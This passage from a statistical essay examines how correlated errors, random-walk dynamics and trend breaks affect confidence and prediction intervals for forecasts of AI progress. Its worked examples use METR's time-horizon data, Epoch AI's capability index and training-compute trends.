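Adding systems from the same period barely increases the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.5 between quarterly releases and fades at a constant rate, it is 0.79 between monthly ones. Three years of monthly releases then give 36 points but an effective sample size of 4.1, compared with 4.0 for the 12 quarterly points. More systems would still average out any measurement error that is independent between systems.

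In a long series, correlation between errors widens the band much more if it fades slowly. *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (Matalas and Sankarasubramanian, 2003) compares first-order autocorrelation with a "long-memory" process of the kind used for river flows, in which even distant errors stay related. With a lag-1 correlation of 0.5 and 25 points, first-order autocorrelation inflates the slope's variance by a factor of 2.5 and the long-memory process by 2.3. With 1,000 points the factors are 3.0 and 19.8, and the long-memory process would make the interval 4.4 times as wide as it would be with independent errors. The lag-1 correlation alone is therefore not enough to calculate the right width for a fit to hundreds of AI systems.

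### Why the factor is approximate with twelve points

In a short series, many pairs of points lie on opposite sides of the middle date, and an error shared by both ends shifts the whole line up or down instead of tilting it. With 12 evenly spaced points, cₖ is 0.75 for immediate neighbours, 0.07 for points four steps apart and negative beyond that, so at ρ = 0.5 the variance of the slope rises 2.06-fold rather than threefold. For the same ρ, Matalas and Sankarasubramanian give exact factors of 1.2 with five points and 2.5 with 25.

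This would make the large-sample correction too large if the forecaster knew the true size of the errors. But the fitted line follows runs of errors, so the residuals are smaller than the errors. With 12 points and ρ = 0.5, s² averages 73% of σ². The textbook standard error is too small both because it ignores the correlation and because s² underestimates σ², and the combined effect brings the required widening back to 1.68. The table gives the results for other values of ρ, also with 12 evenly spaced points.

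| ρ | Variance of the slope, compared with independent errors | s² as a share of σ² | Required widening of the interval | Large-sample widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.56 times | 87% | 1.34 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.5 | 2.06 times | 73% | 1.68 times | 1.73 times |
| 0.7 | 2.51 times | 51% | 2.22 times | 2.38 times |
| 0.9 | 1.88 times | 19% | 3.15 times | 4.36 times |

The simple factor works well up to a ρ of about 0.7, partly by luck. The effective sample size is less well defined, because it depends on what the forecaster is estimating. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which deals with simulations of fluid flow, gives a formula for averages that reduces the weight of distant pairs of points in short series. With this formula, 12 points with a ρ of 0.5 have an effective sample size of 4.5. For the slope, the effective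 sample size is 12 divided by 2.06, or 5.8.

A smaller effective sample also raises the multiplier t. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) sets the degrees of freedom, which determine t, to the effective sample size minus 2. With an effective size of four, the 95% multiplier rises from 2.23 to 4.30, and the interval becomes 3.3 times as wide instead of 1.73 times. That rule is for long records, so it is a poor guide to the width for 12 points. Adjustments of this kind can also overcorrect. Zwiers and von Storch found in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean* that tests based on an effective sample size are often too cautious. Kirchner relays a warning from Nychka and colleagues that intervals are likely to be unreliable when the effective sample size is below six, which happens with 12 points once ρ exceeds one third.

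### When errors never fade

As ρ approaches 1, errors take longer and longer to fade. In the limiting case, a random walk with drift, they don't fade at all:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average step and nₜ is an independent shock with a standard deviation of K. If a chip shortage held back AI systems for a year, a trend with independent errors would return to its old line as soon as the shortage ended. A random walk would continue at the usual rate from the lower level, so the loss would be permanent. Economists call the first kind of series trend-stationary and the second difference-stationary.

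Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the forecast error for the random walk. A forecaster who has seen m past steps estimates the drift as the total change divided by m, which uses only the first and last points. The forecast for τ steps ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift, μ̂. Subtracting it from the actual outcome leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

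The estimated drift is an average of m independent steps, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The future shocks contribute K² each, or K²τ in total. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. At longer horizons, the term for uncertainty about the drift is larger.

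The regression band also eventually widens with the horizon, τ. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) showed that once the forecaster has to estimate the trend, the variance grows with the square of the horizon for both the regression and the random walk. But the regression formula has no term for accumulating shocks, and its squared term is much smaller. For a long series of n points, that term is about 12τ²/n³ times the residual variance, compared with τ²/m times K² for the random walk.

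An invented example makes the difference concrete. Take 13 quarterly data points from a random walk with shocks of 0.3 doublings. For a series of exactly this length, the residual variance around a fitted line happens to equal K² on average, so both methods would start from about the same estimate of the noise. Both also use the same multiplier, 2.20. The 95% prediction intervals have these half-widths:

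| Time after the last point | Regression line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | ±0.77 doublings | ±0.69 doublings |
| One year | ±0.84 doublings | ±1.52 doublings |
| Three years | ±1.12 doublings | ±3.23 doublings |
| Six years | ±1.62 doublings | ±5.60 doublings |

After three years, the top of the regression band is about five times its bottom, while the top of the random-walk band is almost 90 times its bottom. Since the data in this example come from a random walk, the regression's 95% band would contain the outcome only about half the time. The regression's standard error for the slope is too small by a factor of 4.1.

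That factor grows with the square root of the number of points. In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) simulated random walks of 100 points and fitted lines to them. The slopes varied about 12 times as much as the regression's standard error implied. When they instead fitted a random walk to data with a fixed trend and independent errors, the reported standard error of the growth rate was about ten times too large.

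Real data rarely show whether a fixed trend or a random walk is the right description. Clements and Hendry applied both to British national income from 1870 to 1993, with forecast horizons of 25 to 100 years. The fixed trend's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The fixed trend forecast better at the two longest horizons and worse at the two shortest. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compared the two approaches on 14 annual US series and found that the one with permanent shocks regularly forecast better.

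A band can be even wider than a random walk implies, because the walk's steps can also be correlated. Farmer and Lafond allow each step to carry over a fraction θ of the previous shock. At long horizons, this multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). For θ = 0.63, the value that best matched their forecast errors for 53 technologies, the factor is 1.9.

### Where the forecast should start

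Correlation also moves the centre of the band. The latest AI system lies above the line. If errors are independent, this affects the forecast only through its influence on the fitted line. If errors persist, the next system will probably lie above the line too. With first-order autocorrelation, the best forecast is the height of the line plus ρ^τ times the latest residual.

Suppose the latest system is 0.8 doublings above the line. At ρ = 0.5, the forecast should be 0.4 doublings above the line one step ahead and only 0.05 above it four steps ahead. In a random walk, the full 0.8 doublings remain at every horizon, so the forecast starts from the latest point. At 207 days per doubling, this brings every forecast date forward by more than five months. In METR's data, starting the forecast from o3 instead of the fitted line similarly brings the arrival of one-month tasks forward by about half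 a year.

Starting a forecast from the wrong point increases its error by the largest factor at short range. For random walks of 200 points, Clements and Hendry calculate that extending the fitted line, rather than starting from the latest point, makes the mean squared error about 28 times larger one step ahead, but only about 1.2 times larger at very long range. With 13 points, the error is 2.2 times larger one step ahead and 1.17 times larger 12 steps ahead. If the trend is really fixed, starting from the latest point carries that point's error into the forecast and doubles the mean squared error, even if the forecaster knows the growth rate.

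This is a risk with time horizons because the newest systems have the largest measurement errors. A forecaster who suspects both persistent shocks and measurement error should start the forecast somewhere between the trend line and the latest data point.

### What a dozen points can reveal

These calculations assume ρ is known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the residuals, and the estimate, r, is biased downwards. Kirchner puts the bias at about 0.05 for 100 points when r is below 0.5. The bias is much larger for 12 points. Least-squares residuals always sum to zero and have no slope, which forces some of them to alternate in sign. With 12 points, r averages −0.17 when the errors are independent and about 0.15 when the true ρ is 0.5. A forecaster who used 0.15 in the second case would widen the interval by 16% when it needed to be widened by 68%.

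Kirchner's notes give a correction by Nychka and colleagues that adds 0.68/√n to r, which is 0.20 for 12 points. This recovers a little over half of the shortfall in the example, but r still varies a great deal from one short series to the next.

The Durbin-Watson test, the standard check for correlated residuals, has the same weakness. Its statistic is

d = Σ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)² / Σ eᵢ²

where the e's are now residuals. It ranges from 0 to 4 and is approximately 2(1 − r), so values near 2 suggest no correlation and low values suggest positive correlation. The test has two cut-offs, with an inconclusive zone between them. For a line through 12 points, they are about 0.97 and 1.33 at the 5% level. If the true ρ is 0.5, d averages about 1.5, which counts as no evidence of correlation. According to *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, analysts often use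 this test to decide whether to adjust for autocorrelation at all. With a dozen points, that procedure would often lead them to skip a correction they need.

Unit-root tests are used to check whether shocks are permanent. A series with a ρ of 0.9 loses 72% of a shock over 12 steps and a random walk loses none, but a single short series seldom contains enough large shocks to tell the two apart. Farmer and Lafond's series are often 15 or 20 years long, and they consider most of them much too short for such tests. They judged the random walk by the accuracy of its forecasts instead.

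The size of the shocks is uncertain too. If a short run of steps happens to be smooth, the estimated K will be too small and the band too narrow. Student's t distribution, with m − 1 degrees of freedom, allows for this. Its 95% multiplier is 2.20 for 12 steps and 2.78 for five, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. Relative to the estimated K², the average squared error is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what the formula gives, which is a factor of 1.2 for 12 steps and 2 for five.

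### Good fits to random walks

A close fit can be misleading when errors accumulate. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. In 100 simulations, the relationship was significant at the usual 5% level about three quarters of the time. They concluded that the standard error was too small by a factor of 5.6, so an estimate would have to be 11.2 standard errors from zero, not 2, to count as significant.

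Their paper also describes a real case from post-war Britain, in which a regression of consumption on investment-type spending and the money stock had an R² of 0.99. The same regression run on yearly changes had an adjusted R² of −0.03, meaning it explained almost none of the variation.

Regressing a random walk on time gives similar results. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that random walks without drift give an R² of around 0.44, however long the series is, and that conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend. Economists had studied such results mostly by simulation until Phillips and Durlauf (1988) worked out the theory behind them in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*.

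Even with serial correlation, the data show that AI capabilities are growing, since a random walk without drift would not plausibly produce a 3,300-fold rise in six years. It is less clear how precisely the data determine the growth rate, and R² doesn't measure that. A random walk with an average step about 1.2 times its typical shock would give 13 points an R² of around 0.96, the figure that Kwa and colleagues report for time horizons.

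Fitting a straight line to a random walk can also leave residuals that look like a real pattern. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that these residuals tend to form a wave about 0.83 times as long as the sample. A chart would typically show points above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, or the reverse, which a forecaster could easily mistake for an acceleration or a slowdown.

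### When correlation narrows a band

Negative correlation makes neighbouring errors cancel more than independent ones would. At ρ = −0.3 the large-sample factor is 0.54, so the correct interval is 27% narrower than the textbook one. *To be or not to be valid in testing the significance* finds that the ordinary test for a trend remains valid when autocorrelation is mainly negative. Negative correlation might arise if an unusually strong AI system were regularly followed by a modest one.

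Positive correlation can narrow a short-range forecast band because the latest residual helps predict the next one. At ρ = 0.5, the unexplained variance one step ahead falls by a quarter, which makes the band 13% narrower if the trend is well known. This narrowing almost disappears by three steps ahead.

Very strong correlation in a very short series can make the estimated slope more precise. With five points and ρ = 0.9, Matalas and Sankarasubramanian find that the slope's variance is 0.45 times what it would be with independent errors of the same size, because the errors are nearly equal and mostly shift the line up or down. *Revisiting simple linear regression with autocorrelated errors* gives another example in which more autocorrelation doesn't increase the variance. But a forecaster who estimates the error variance from the residuals would still draw too narrow a band. In the five-point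 case, that estimate, s², averages only 10% of the true variance, σ², and the textbook standard error is too small by a factor of 2.1.

Serial correlation hardly widens some bands. An error that is identical for all systems does not affect the slope. When a fit uses hundreds of widely scattered points, nearly all of a prediction interval's width comes from the scatter. For Epoch AI's 428 systems, tripling the variance of the fitted line would widen the prediction interval for the next system by only about 1%, but it would make the confidence interval for the growth rate 1.73 times as wide.

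The factor also doesn't apply to METR's own interval for the doubling time, which leaves out the scatter of AI systems around the trend. The textbook interval, which is based on that scatter, is 181 to 242 days. If ρ were 0.5 and the 12 systems were evenly spaced, the factor would widen it to about 167 to 273 days.

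## Are the residuals of AI trends in fact correlated?

The residuals are probably correlated, though the published evidence is thin. Neither the main text of Kwa and colleagues' paper nor Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis of the ECI, reports a Durbin-Watson statistic or any other test for correlation between neighbouring residuals. But Epoch AI and METR have both published enough data for a rough check. Residuals around a straight line are clearly correlated in the ECI, while METR's latest time horizons include too few systems to settle the question. There are also reasons to expect correlation regardless of what a dozen data points show.

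### Why neighbouring AI systems err together

Developers usually train an AI system in two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base, and a second stage, much of it reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results), turns the base into a product. Several products can share one base. Similar pretraining losses are an indirect sign of this, since the loss measures how badly the base predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss curve for Anthropic's systems. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss. So did OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

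Equal losses don't prove that the base was the same, but other evidence points that way. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares the compute for o1's reasoning training with that for GPT-4o's pretraining, as if o1 had been built on GPT-4o. In its data on time horizons, Epoch AI assumes that xAI's Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3. If a base is unusually good for its date, every system built on it will tend to lie above the trend line. The correlation is imperfect, though, because the second stage of training can make a large difference even when the base is similar. The three Sonnets scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index that oaoage quotes.

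Training methods also spread between companies. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Anthropic had also released reasoning systems. A method like this improves nearly all the leading systems that follow. Developers keep using it, so its effect lasts, more like a shock in a random walk than an error that dies away.

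When a new generation of chips arrives, the developers who receive it can all train larger systems at around the same time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because the newer ones were more powerful.

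Fitting a trend only to record scores can also add correlation between residuals. Epoch AI's index covers 149 AI systems, but the trend uses only the 17 that set a record when they came out. If one record is too high by luck, the next has to beat it, so the next is more likely to be too high as well. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, with an interval from 125.2 to 134.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 a month later and didn't count as a record. If Gemini's true score was near the bottom of its interval, its point on the trend is too high and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been included.

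### Compute estimates that are wrong together

Trends in training compute rely partly on estimates because most developers keep the figures secret. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute from the hardware used or by counting operations, and hardware-based estimates usually need extra assumptions. It bases some other estimates on benchmark scores. This method gives the same figure, 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, for three versions of GPT-4 released between November 2023 and April 2024, so an error in that figure would affect all three data points.

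Anthropic showed in December 2026 that such errors can affect a whole group of systems. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point and said that most Claude systems released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov then lowered an estimate for the entire Opus 4 family at once, from the compute of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to that of about 25,000. He added that Anthropic's largest systems may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the error may not be the same for all of them.

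Overestimating every system on a chart by the same factor would not change the slope, but overestimating only the recent ones would. If a fit covers four years of evenly spaced releases, and every estimate in the last year is twice the true value, the slope is too high by 0.28 doublings per year, and fourfold annual growth appears as 4.9-fold growth. The textbook interval would hardly change, because the recent points would still lie close to the steeper line.

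### Seventeen record-setters

Epoch AI published the score and release date of every system in its analysis, so anyone can test whether the residuals of the 17 record-setters are correlated. The record-setters run from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A single straight line fitted to their scores rises 10.9 points per year. The sum of squared residuals is 237, which reproduces the goodness-of-fit score that Epoch AI reports for its one-line fit.

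The residuals come in long runs of the same sign. GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 are 7.8 and 4.1 points above the line. The next five record-setters, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to o1-mini that September, are all below it, three of them by about 6 points. Six of the last seven are above it. The lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.47, whereas independent errors on these dates would give −0.12 on average. The Durbin-Watson statistic is 0.95, below the lower cut-off of 1.13 for 17 points, so the positive correlation is significant at the 5% level.

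If the true correlation is also 0.47, the large-sample factor makes the 95% interval for the slope 1.7 times as wide, increasing it from ±1.5 to ±2.5 points per year. This correction is rough because the lag-1 figure does not account for the uneven gaps between releases, which range from five days to almost a year. The early scores are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122.

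These runs could come from lasting shocks, but a straight line fitted to a trend that bends will also leave long runs of residuals on one side. With Epoch AI's preferred fit, which allows the slope to change once, in April 2024, the lag-1 autocorrelation falls to 0.23 and the Durbin-Watson statistic rises to 1.28, which is no longer clear evidence of correlation. About half of the apparent correlation may therefore come from fitting the wrong curve. Whether the runs come from shocks or a bend, the textbook band around a single straight line is too narrow.

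### Seven time horizons

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 gives a smaller example. The table shows seven systems for which METR printed new time horizons. Each has a longer horizon than the earlier systems in the table. The residuals are from a line fitted to the base-2 logarithm of the horizon.

| AI system | Release date | Time horizon | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | +1.20 doublings |
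| GPT-4 (November version) | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | −0.57 doublings |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 minutes | −1.54 doublings |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | −0.15 doublings |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | +0.47 doublings |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | +0.43 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | +0.17 doublings |

The slope is 2.8 doublings per year, or one every 131 days, which matches METR's own fit to a larger set of systems. The signs of the residuals form three runs: one plus, three minuses and three pluses. This is only weak evidence of correlation, because randomly shuffling four pluses and three minuses would produce three runs or fewer one time in five.

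The lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.14, but fitting a line to so few points lowers this figure by making the residuals tend to alternate in sign. The effect is stronger with seven points than with twelve. With these dates, r would average −0.28 if the errors were independent and only about −0.1 if the true correlation were 0.5. The measured value is 1.6 standard deviations above the average for independent errors. The Durbin-Watson statistic is 1.40, just above the upper cut-off of 1.36 for seven points, which is no evidence of correlation by that test. Seven points are too few to establish whether the errors are correlated.

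The first three systems also account for 90% of the sum of squared residuals. Their horizons are between 3.5 and 5 minutes, within the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian's curve substantially changed the horizons of six systems in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. Much of the scatter in this example may therefore come from the measuring scale rather than uneven progress.

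### Three bands from the same points

The seven points provide little evidence about correlation, but the band depends heavily on what a forecaster assumes about it. The next table gives 95% bands for November 2027, two years after Claude Opus 4.5. The first band converts METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, into doublings over two years and starts from the fitted line. The second is the textbook prediction interval. The third comes from a random walk with drift, adjusted for the uneven gaps between releases.

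| Method | 95% half-width | Range for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's interval for the slope | ±1.1 doublings | 110 to 540 hours |
| Regression prediction interval | ±4.1 doublings | 13 to 4,000 hours |
| Random walk with drift | ±7.3 doublings | 1 to 25,000 hours |

METR's interval is the narrowest because it covers only the measurement error in the slope. The regression interval adds the scatter of the systems around the line, and its multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96 because there are only seven points. In the random walk, every past surprise has a permanent effect and new ones can occur.

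The random-walk band is too wide to take literally. Its lower end is about one hour, but Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of more than five hours, and the record can't go down. More importantly, the calculation treats measurement noise as lasting shocks. If METR overestimates one system's horizon and underestimates the next, the calculation treats the errors as a real fall in capability followed by a recovery.

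METR's error bars imply errors with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings for the seven systems. If these errors were independent, they would account for about two thirds of the estimated variance of the shocks, and removing that part would narrow the band from ±7.3 to about ±4.3 doublings. The true reduction is probably smaller, because errors that neighbouring systems share don't create false steps between them.

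The regression band is also sensitive to a single model's date. It uses GPT-4o's launch date, May 2024, but Epoch AI dates the version METR tested on its older tasks to November 2024. Using the later date widens the band from ±4.1 to ±6.3 doublings.

The seven systems are also only a subset of METR's data, with nothing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's older measurements, which Epoch AI reproduces with release dates, fill that gap. They include 13 record-setting systems from March 2023 to November 2025. Their doubling time is 173 days, and the typical size of their residuals is 0.37 doublings, compared with 0.96 for the seven systems. The regression prediction interval two years ahead shrinks to ±1.2 doublings, almost the same as the band from METR's slope interval. The evidence on correlation is no clearer, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.15 and a Durbin-Watson statistic of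 1.15, which falls in the inconclusive range.

The extra points widen the random walk's band to ±9.9 doublings, and 94% of the estimated shock variance comes from two pairs of releases. GPT-5 came out two days after Claude Opus 4.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had 1.8 times its horizon. The second jump probably reflects differences between two companies' products and error in METR's measurements of both. If it were typical of five days of progress, AI capabilities would be wildly unpredictable from month to month. A usable random walk would have to estimate measurement noise separately from lasting shocks.

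### Do shared errors cancel?

METR's main argument for trusting its trend is that the errors in its time horizons are shared across AI systems. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI systems. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every system's horizon would be too long, which would raise the trend line without changing its slope.

There is good evidence that the errors are shared. The 13 older record-setters lie closer to their trend line than METR's error bars would suggest if the systems' errors were independent. Kwa and colleagues also found that AI systems tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between systems.

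Two systems on METR's chart can differ clearly even if their error bars overlap, because the systems may share much of their error. This also answers a common criticism of the chart, that the error bars on individual systems are too wide to compare neighbours. The 95% intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes) and GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes) overlap heavily. If the errors were independent, the two systems would differ by only 1.3 standard errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the difference would be 2.6 standard errors, because most of the uncertainty would affect both systems equally. Epoch AI changed its index in November 2026 partly for this reason. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version that allows direct comparisons between AI systems and better-justified uncertainty estimates.

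However, shared errors cancel in the slope only if they affect old and new systems equally. If 2023 systems share one error and 2025 systems share another, the errors are serially correlated and the fitted line tilts. The next table uses METR's error bars for the seven systems to show how much it matters which systems share an error.

| How the seven systems share measurement error | 95% half-width for the slope |
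|---|---|
| One error common to all seven | ±0.05 doublings per year |
| Independent errors | ±0.43 doublings per year |
| One error for the first three, another for the last four | ±0.70 doublings per year |
| METR's published interval | ±0.57 doublings per year |

METR's interval is wider than the one for independent errors, even though METR's fit includes more systems than these seven. It would be narrower if shared errors largely cancelled. A likely reason they don't is that the horizon estimates for old and new systems depend on different tasks. The estimate for a system with a four-minute horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes, while GPT-5's depends mostly on tasks of several hours. If METR happened to draw unusually hard long tasks, the estimates for recent systems would all fall, while those for the GPT-4 versions would barely change.

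When METR switched to new tasks, horizons also fell for the three earliest systems and rose for the four later ones. On the log scale, a shift common to all seven systems accounts for only about a tenth of the sum of squared changes in their horizons, and a tilt of the trend line accounts for about three fifths. The new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty, so this change may exaggerate the usual pattern.

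Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute found another sign of errors shared by groups of systems. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Ududec took METR's logistic fit and calculated the gaps between the predicted and actual results on each task. If the fit were adequate, one system's gaps should be unrelated to another's. Instead, they were correlated in blocks, with groups of systems beating or missing the predictions on the same tasks.

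These gaps are between predicted and actual task results, not between a time horizon and the trend over time, so they don't directly measure serial correlation. But if the systems in a block were released close together, the errors in their horizons would be serially correlated. Ududec then tried another statistical model, which treats a long task as a sequence of steps that must all succeed. The blocks of systems disappeared, although similar blocks of tasks remained. At least part of the shared error therefore came from METR's choice of curve, and a better curve could remove it. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that such a change would leave the overall trend much the same. When they plotted each system's underlying ability instead of its time horizon, the values were almost identical to METR's estimates after rescaling.

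METR's argument still has some merit, because its bootstrap resamples the tasks for all systems together. When a draw contains unusually hard long tasks, the estimates for recent systems all fall, which changes the slope. The published interval therefore already includes the serial correlation that comes from which existing tasks were chosen. Widening the interval again for this correlation would count the same error twice.

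But neither the cancellation argument nor the bootstrap accounts for real shocks to progress. If a new training method improves every system released after late 2024, the rise will appear across all the tasks, and better measurement won't remove it. METR's bootstrap keeps the same AI systems in every draw, so it can't show how the trend would have looked if the method had arrived a year later. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, so chance alone would rarely put it that far from the line. They suggest that progress may have been faster since 2024, but a one-off jump that later systems inherit could also put o3 above the line. The gap would keep growing if the trend were faster and stay constant after a one-off jump, so o3 alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

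## What do trend breaks and the choice of curve do to a forecast?

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope or level. If a forecaster fits one straight line across a break, the residuals come in runs of the same sign, as they do when errors are correlated. But the two cases lead to different forecasts, because the data return to the old line when correlated errors fade, and move further from it after a change of slope. Growth in training compute slowed around 2018, and growth in AI capability scores sped up in 2024. Both times, the new growth rate fell outside the interval that the earlier data gave for the old one.

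### A bend looks like correlated errors

Suppose twelve AI systems are released three months apart, and growth is 1.5 doublings per year in the first half and 3 in the second, with no other errors. A single line fitted to all twelve points has a slope of 2.25 doublings per year. The residuals start at +0.47 doublings, fall to −0.47 in the middle and rise back to +0.47. Their lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.68, and the Durbin-Watson statistic is 0.29, far below the lower cut-off of 0.97. If the systems also have independent scatter of 0.3 doublings, the lag-1 autocorrelation still averages about 0.3, twice the average for twelve points whose errors are in fact autocorrelated, with ρ = 0.5.

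The same residuals support very different forecasts for three years after the last system:

| Explanation of the residuals | Forecast compared with the single line | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors that fade (ρ = 0.5) | no difference | 1.0 |
| Lasting shocks, unchanged average growth | +0.47 doublings | 1.4 |
| A break in the slope | +2.7 doublings | 6.6 |

With scatter of 0.3 doublings, the textbook 95% prediction interval around the single line is about ±1.8 doublings, so it misses the outcome if the break is real. Increasing the slope's interval by the factor of 1.7 for ρ = 0.5 widens the band to about ±2.8 doublings, just enough to include the outcome. Correcting for autocorrelation can therefore give some protection against a break the forecaster hasn't noticed, but the band is still centred in the wrong place.

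### Training compute after 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) found that compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold rise. OpenAI thought that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far beyond the abilities of the time.

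Compute grows 205,000-fold in five years if it doubles every 3.4 months, but 1,300-fold at the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI later found for frontier systems after 2018. The older rate would have overshot by a factor of about 160. Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth is 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold, which puts that factor between 70 and 340. Extrapolating the older rate from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3 in May 2020 gives 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations by March 2023, about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

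The slowdown looked even sharper at first. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 note, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once in three years, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Outliers probably explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's later figure. OpenAI's chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system whose training consisted mostly of simulated games. An outlier like this can hold the record for years while other large systems catch up. According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master alone make growth at the frontier look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

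Epoch AI compared a single line with two kinds of break. In one, the line bends but stays connected. In the other, it can also jump to a new level. For each kind, it chose the break date with the best fit, excluding dates that would leave fewer than ten systems on one side. The growth rate since the break depends on both choices:

| AlphaGo systems | Kind of break | Growth per year since the break | Growth over five years |
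|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Bend | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | 1,300-fold |
| Excluded | Jump allowed | 4.8-fold (3.8 to 6.0) | 2,600-fold |
| Included | Bend | 3.3-fold (2.8 to 4.1) | 410-fold |
| Included | Jump allowed | 4.4-fold (3.7 to 5.3) | 1,600-fold |

The date of the bend is even less certain than the rate. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, the interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. (Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix.) If the fitted line is allowed to jump, the interval widens to September 2014 through June 2020.

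A line with a bend fitted the frontier data better than a straight line in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. But when Epoch AI fitted each to nine tenths of the systems and predicted the rest, the bend reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The bend can still change a forecast a great deal, because the two lines diverge most after the last data point. Epoch AI found no clear break among notable systems as a whole. It suggests that early developers had more computing power available than they were using, and that growth slowed once training runs needed large dedicated clusters, but it isn't confident in this explanation.

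### The acceleration of 2024

The 17 record-setting systems on the ECI show an acceleration instead. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the range. It fitted two connected lines for each date, and the sum of squared residuals was smallest for 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

Two connected lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used scores that penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

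AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k × ln(n), which is a heavier penalty for 17 points. Lower scores are better. The bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. In 2,000 bootstrap samples, the bend had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time.

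The 90% interval for the rate is 6 to 11 points per year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The later rate could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the break could have come between March 2023 and August 2024.

These scores treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, which doesn't fully account for the search used to find it. If Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance, a standard test would give a 0.7% probability of an improvement in fit this large by chance. But with evenly spaced points, independent errors and no real break, searching the middle 80% of a series finds a bend that is "significant" at the 5% level about one time in five. Allowing for the search raises the 0.7% to at most about 4%, which is still evidence of a break, though much weaker.

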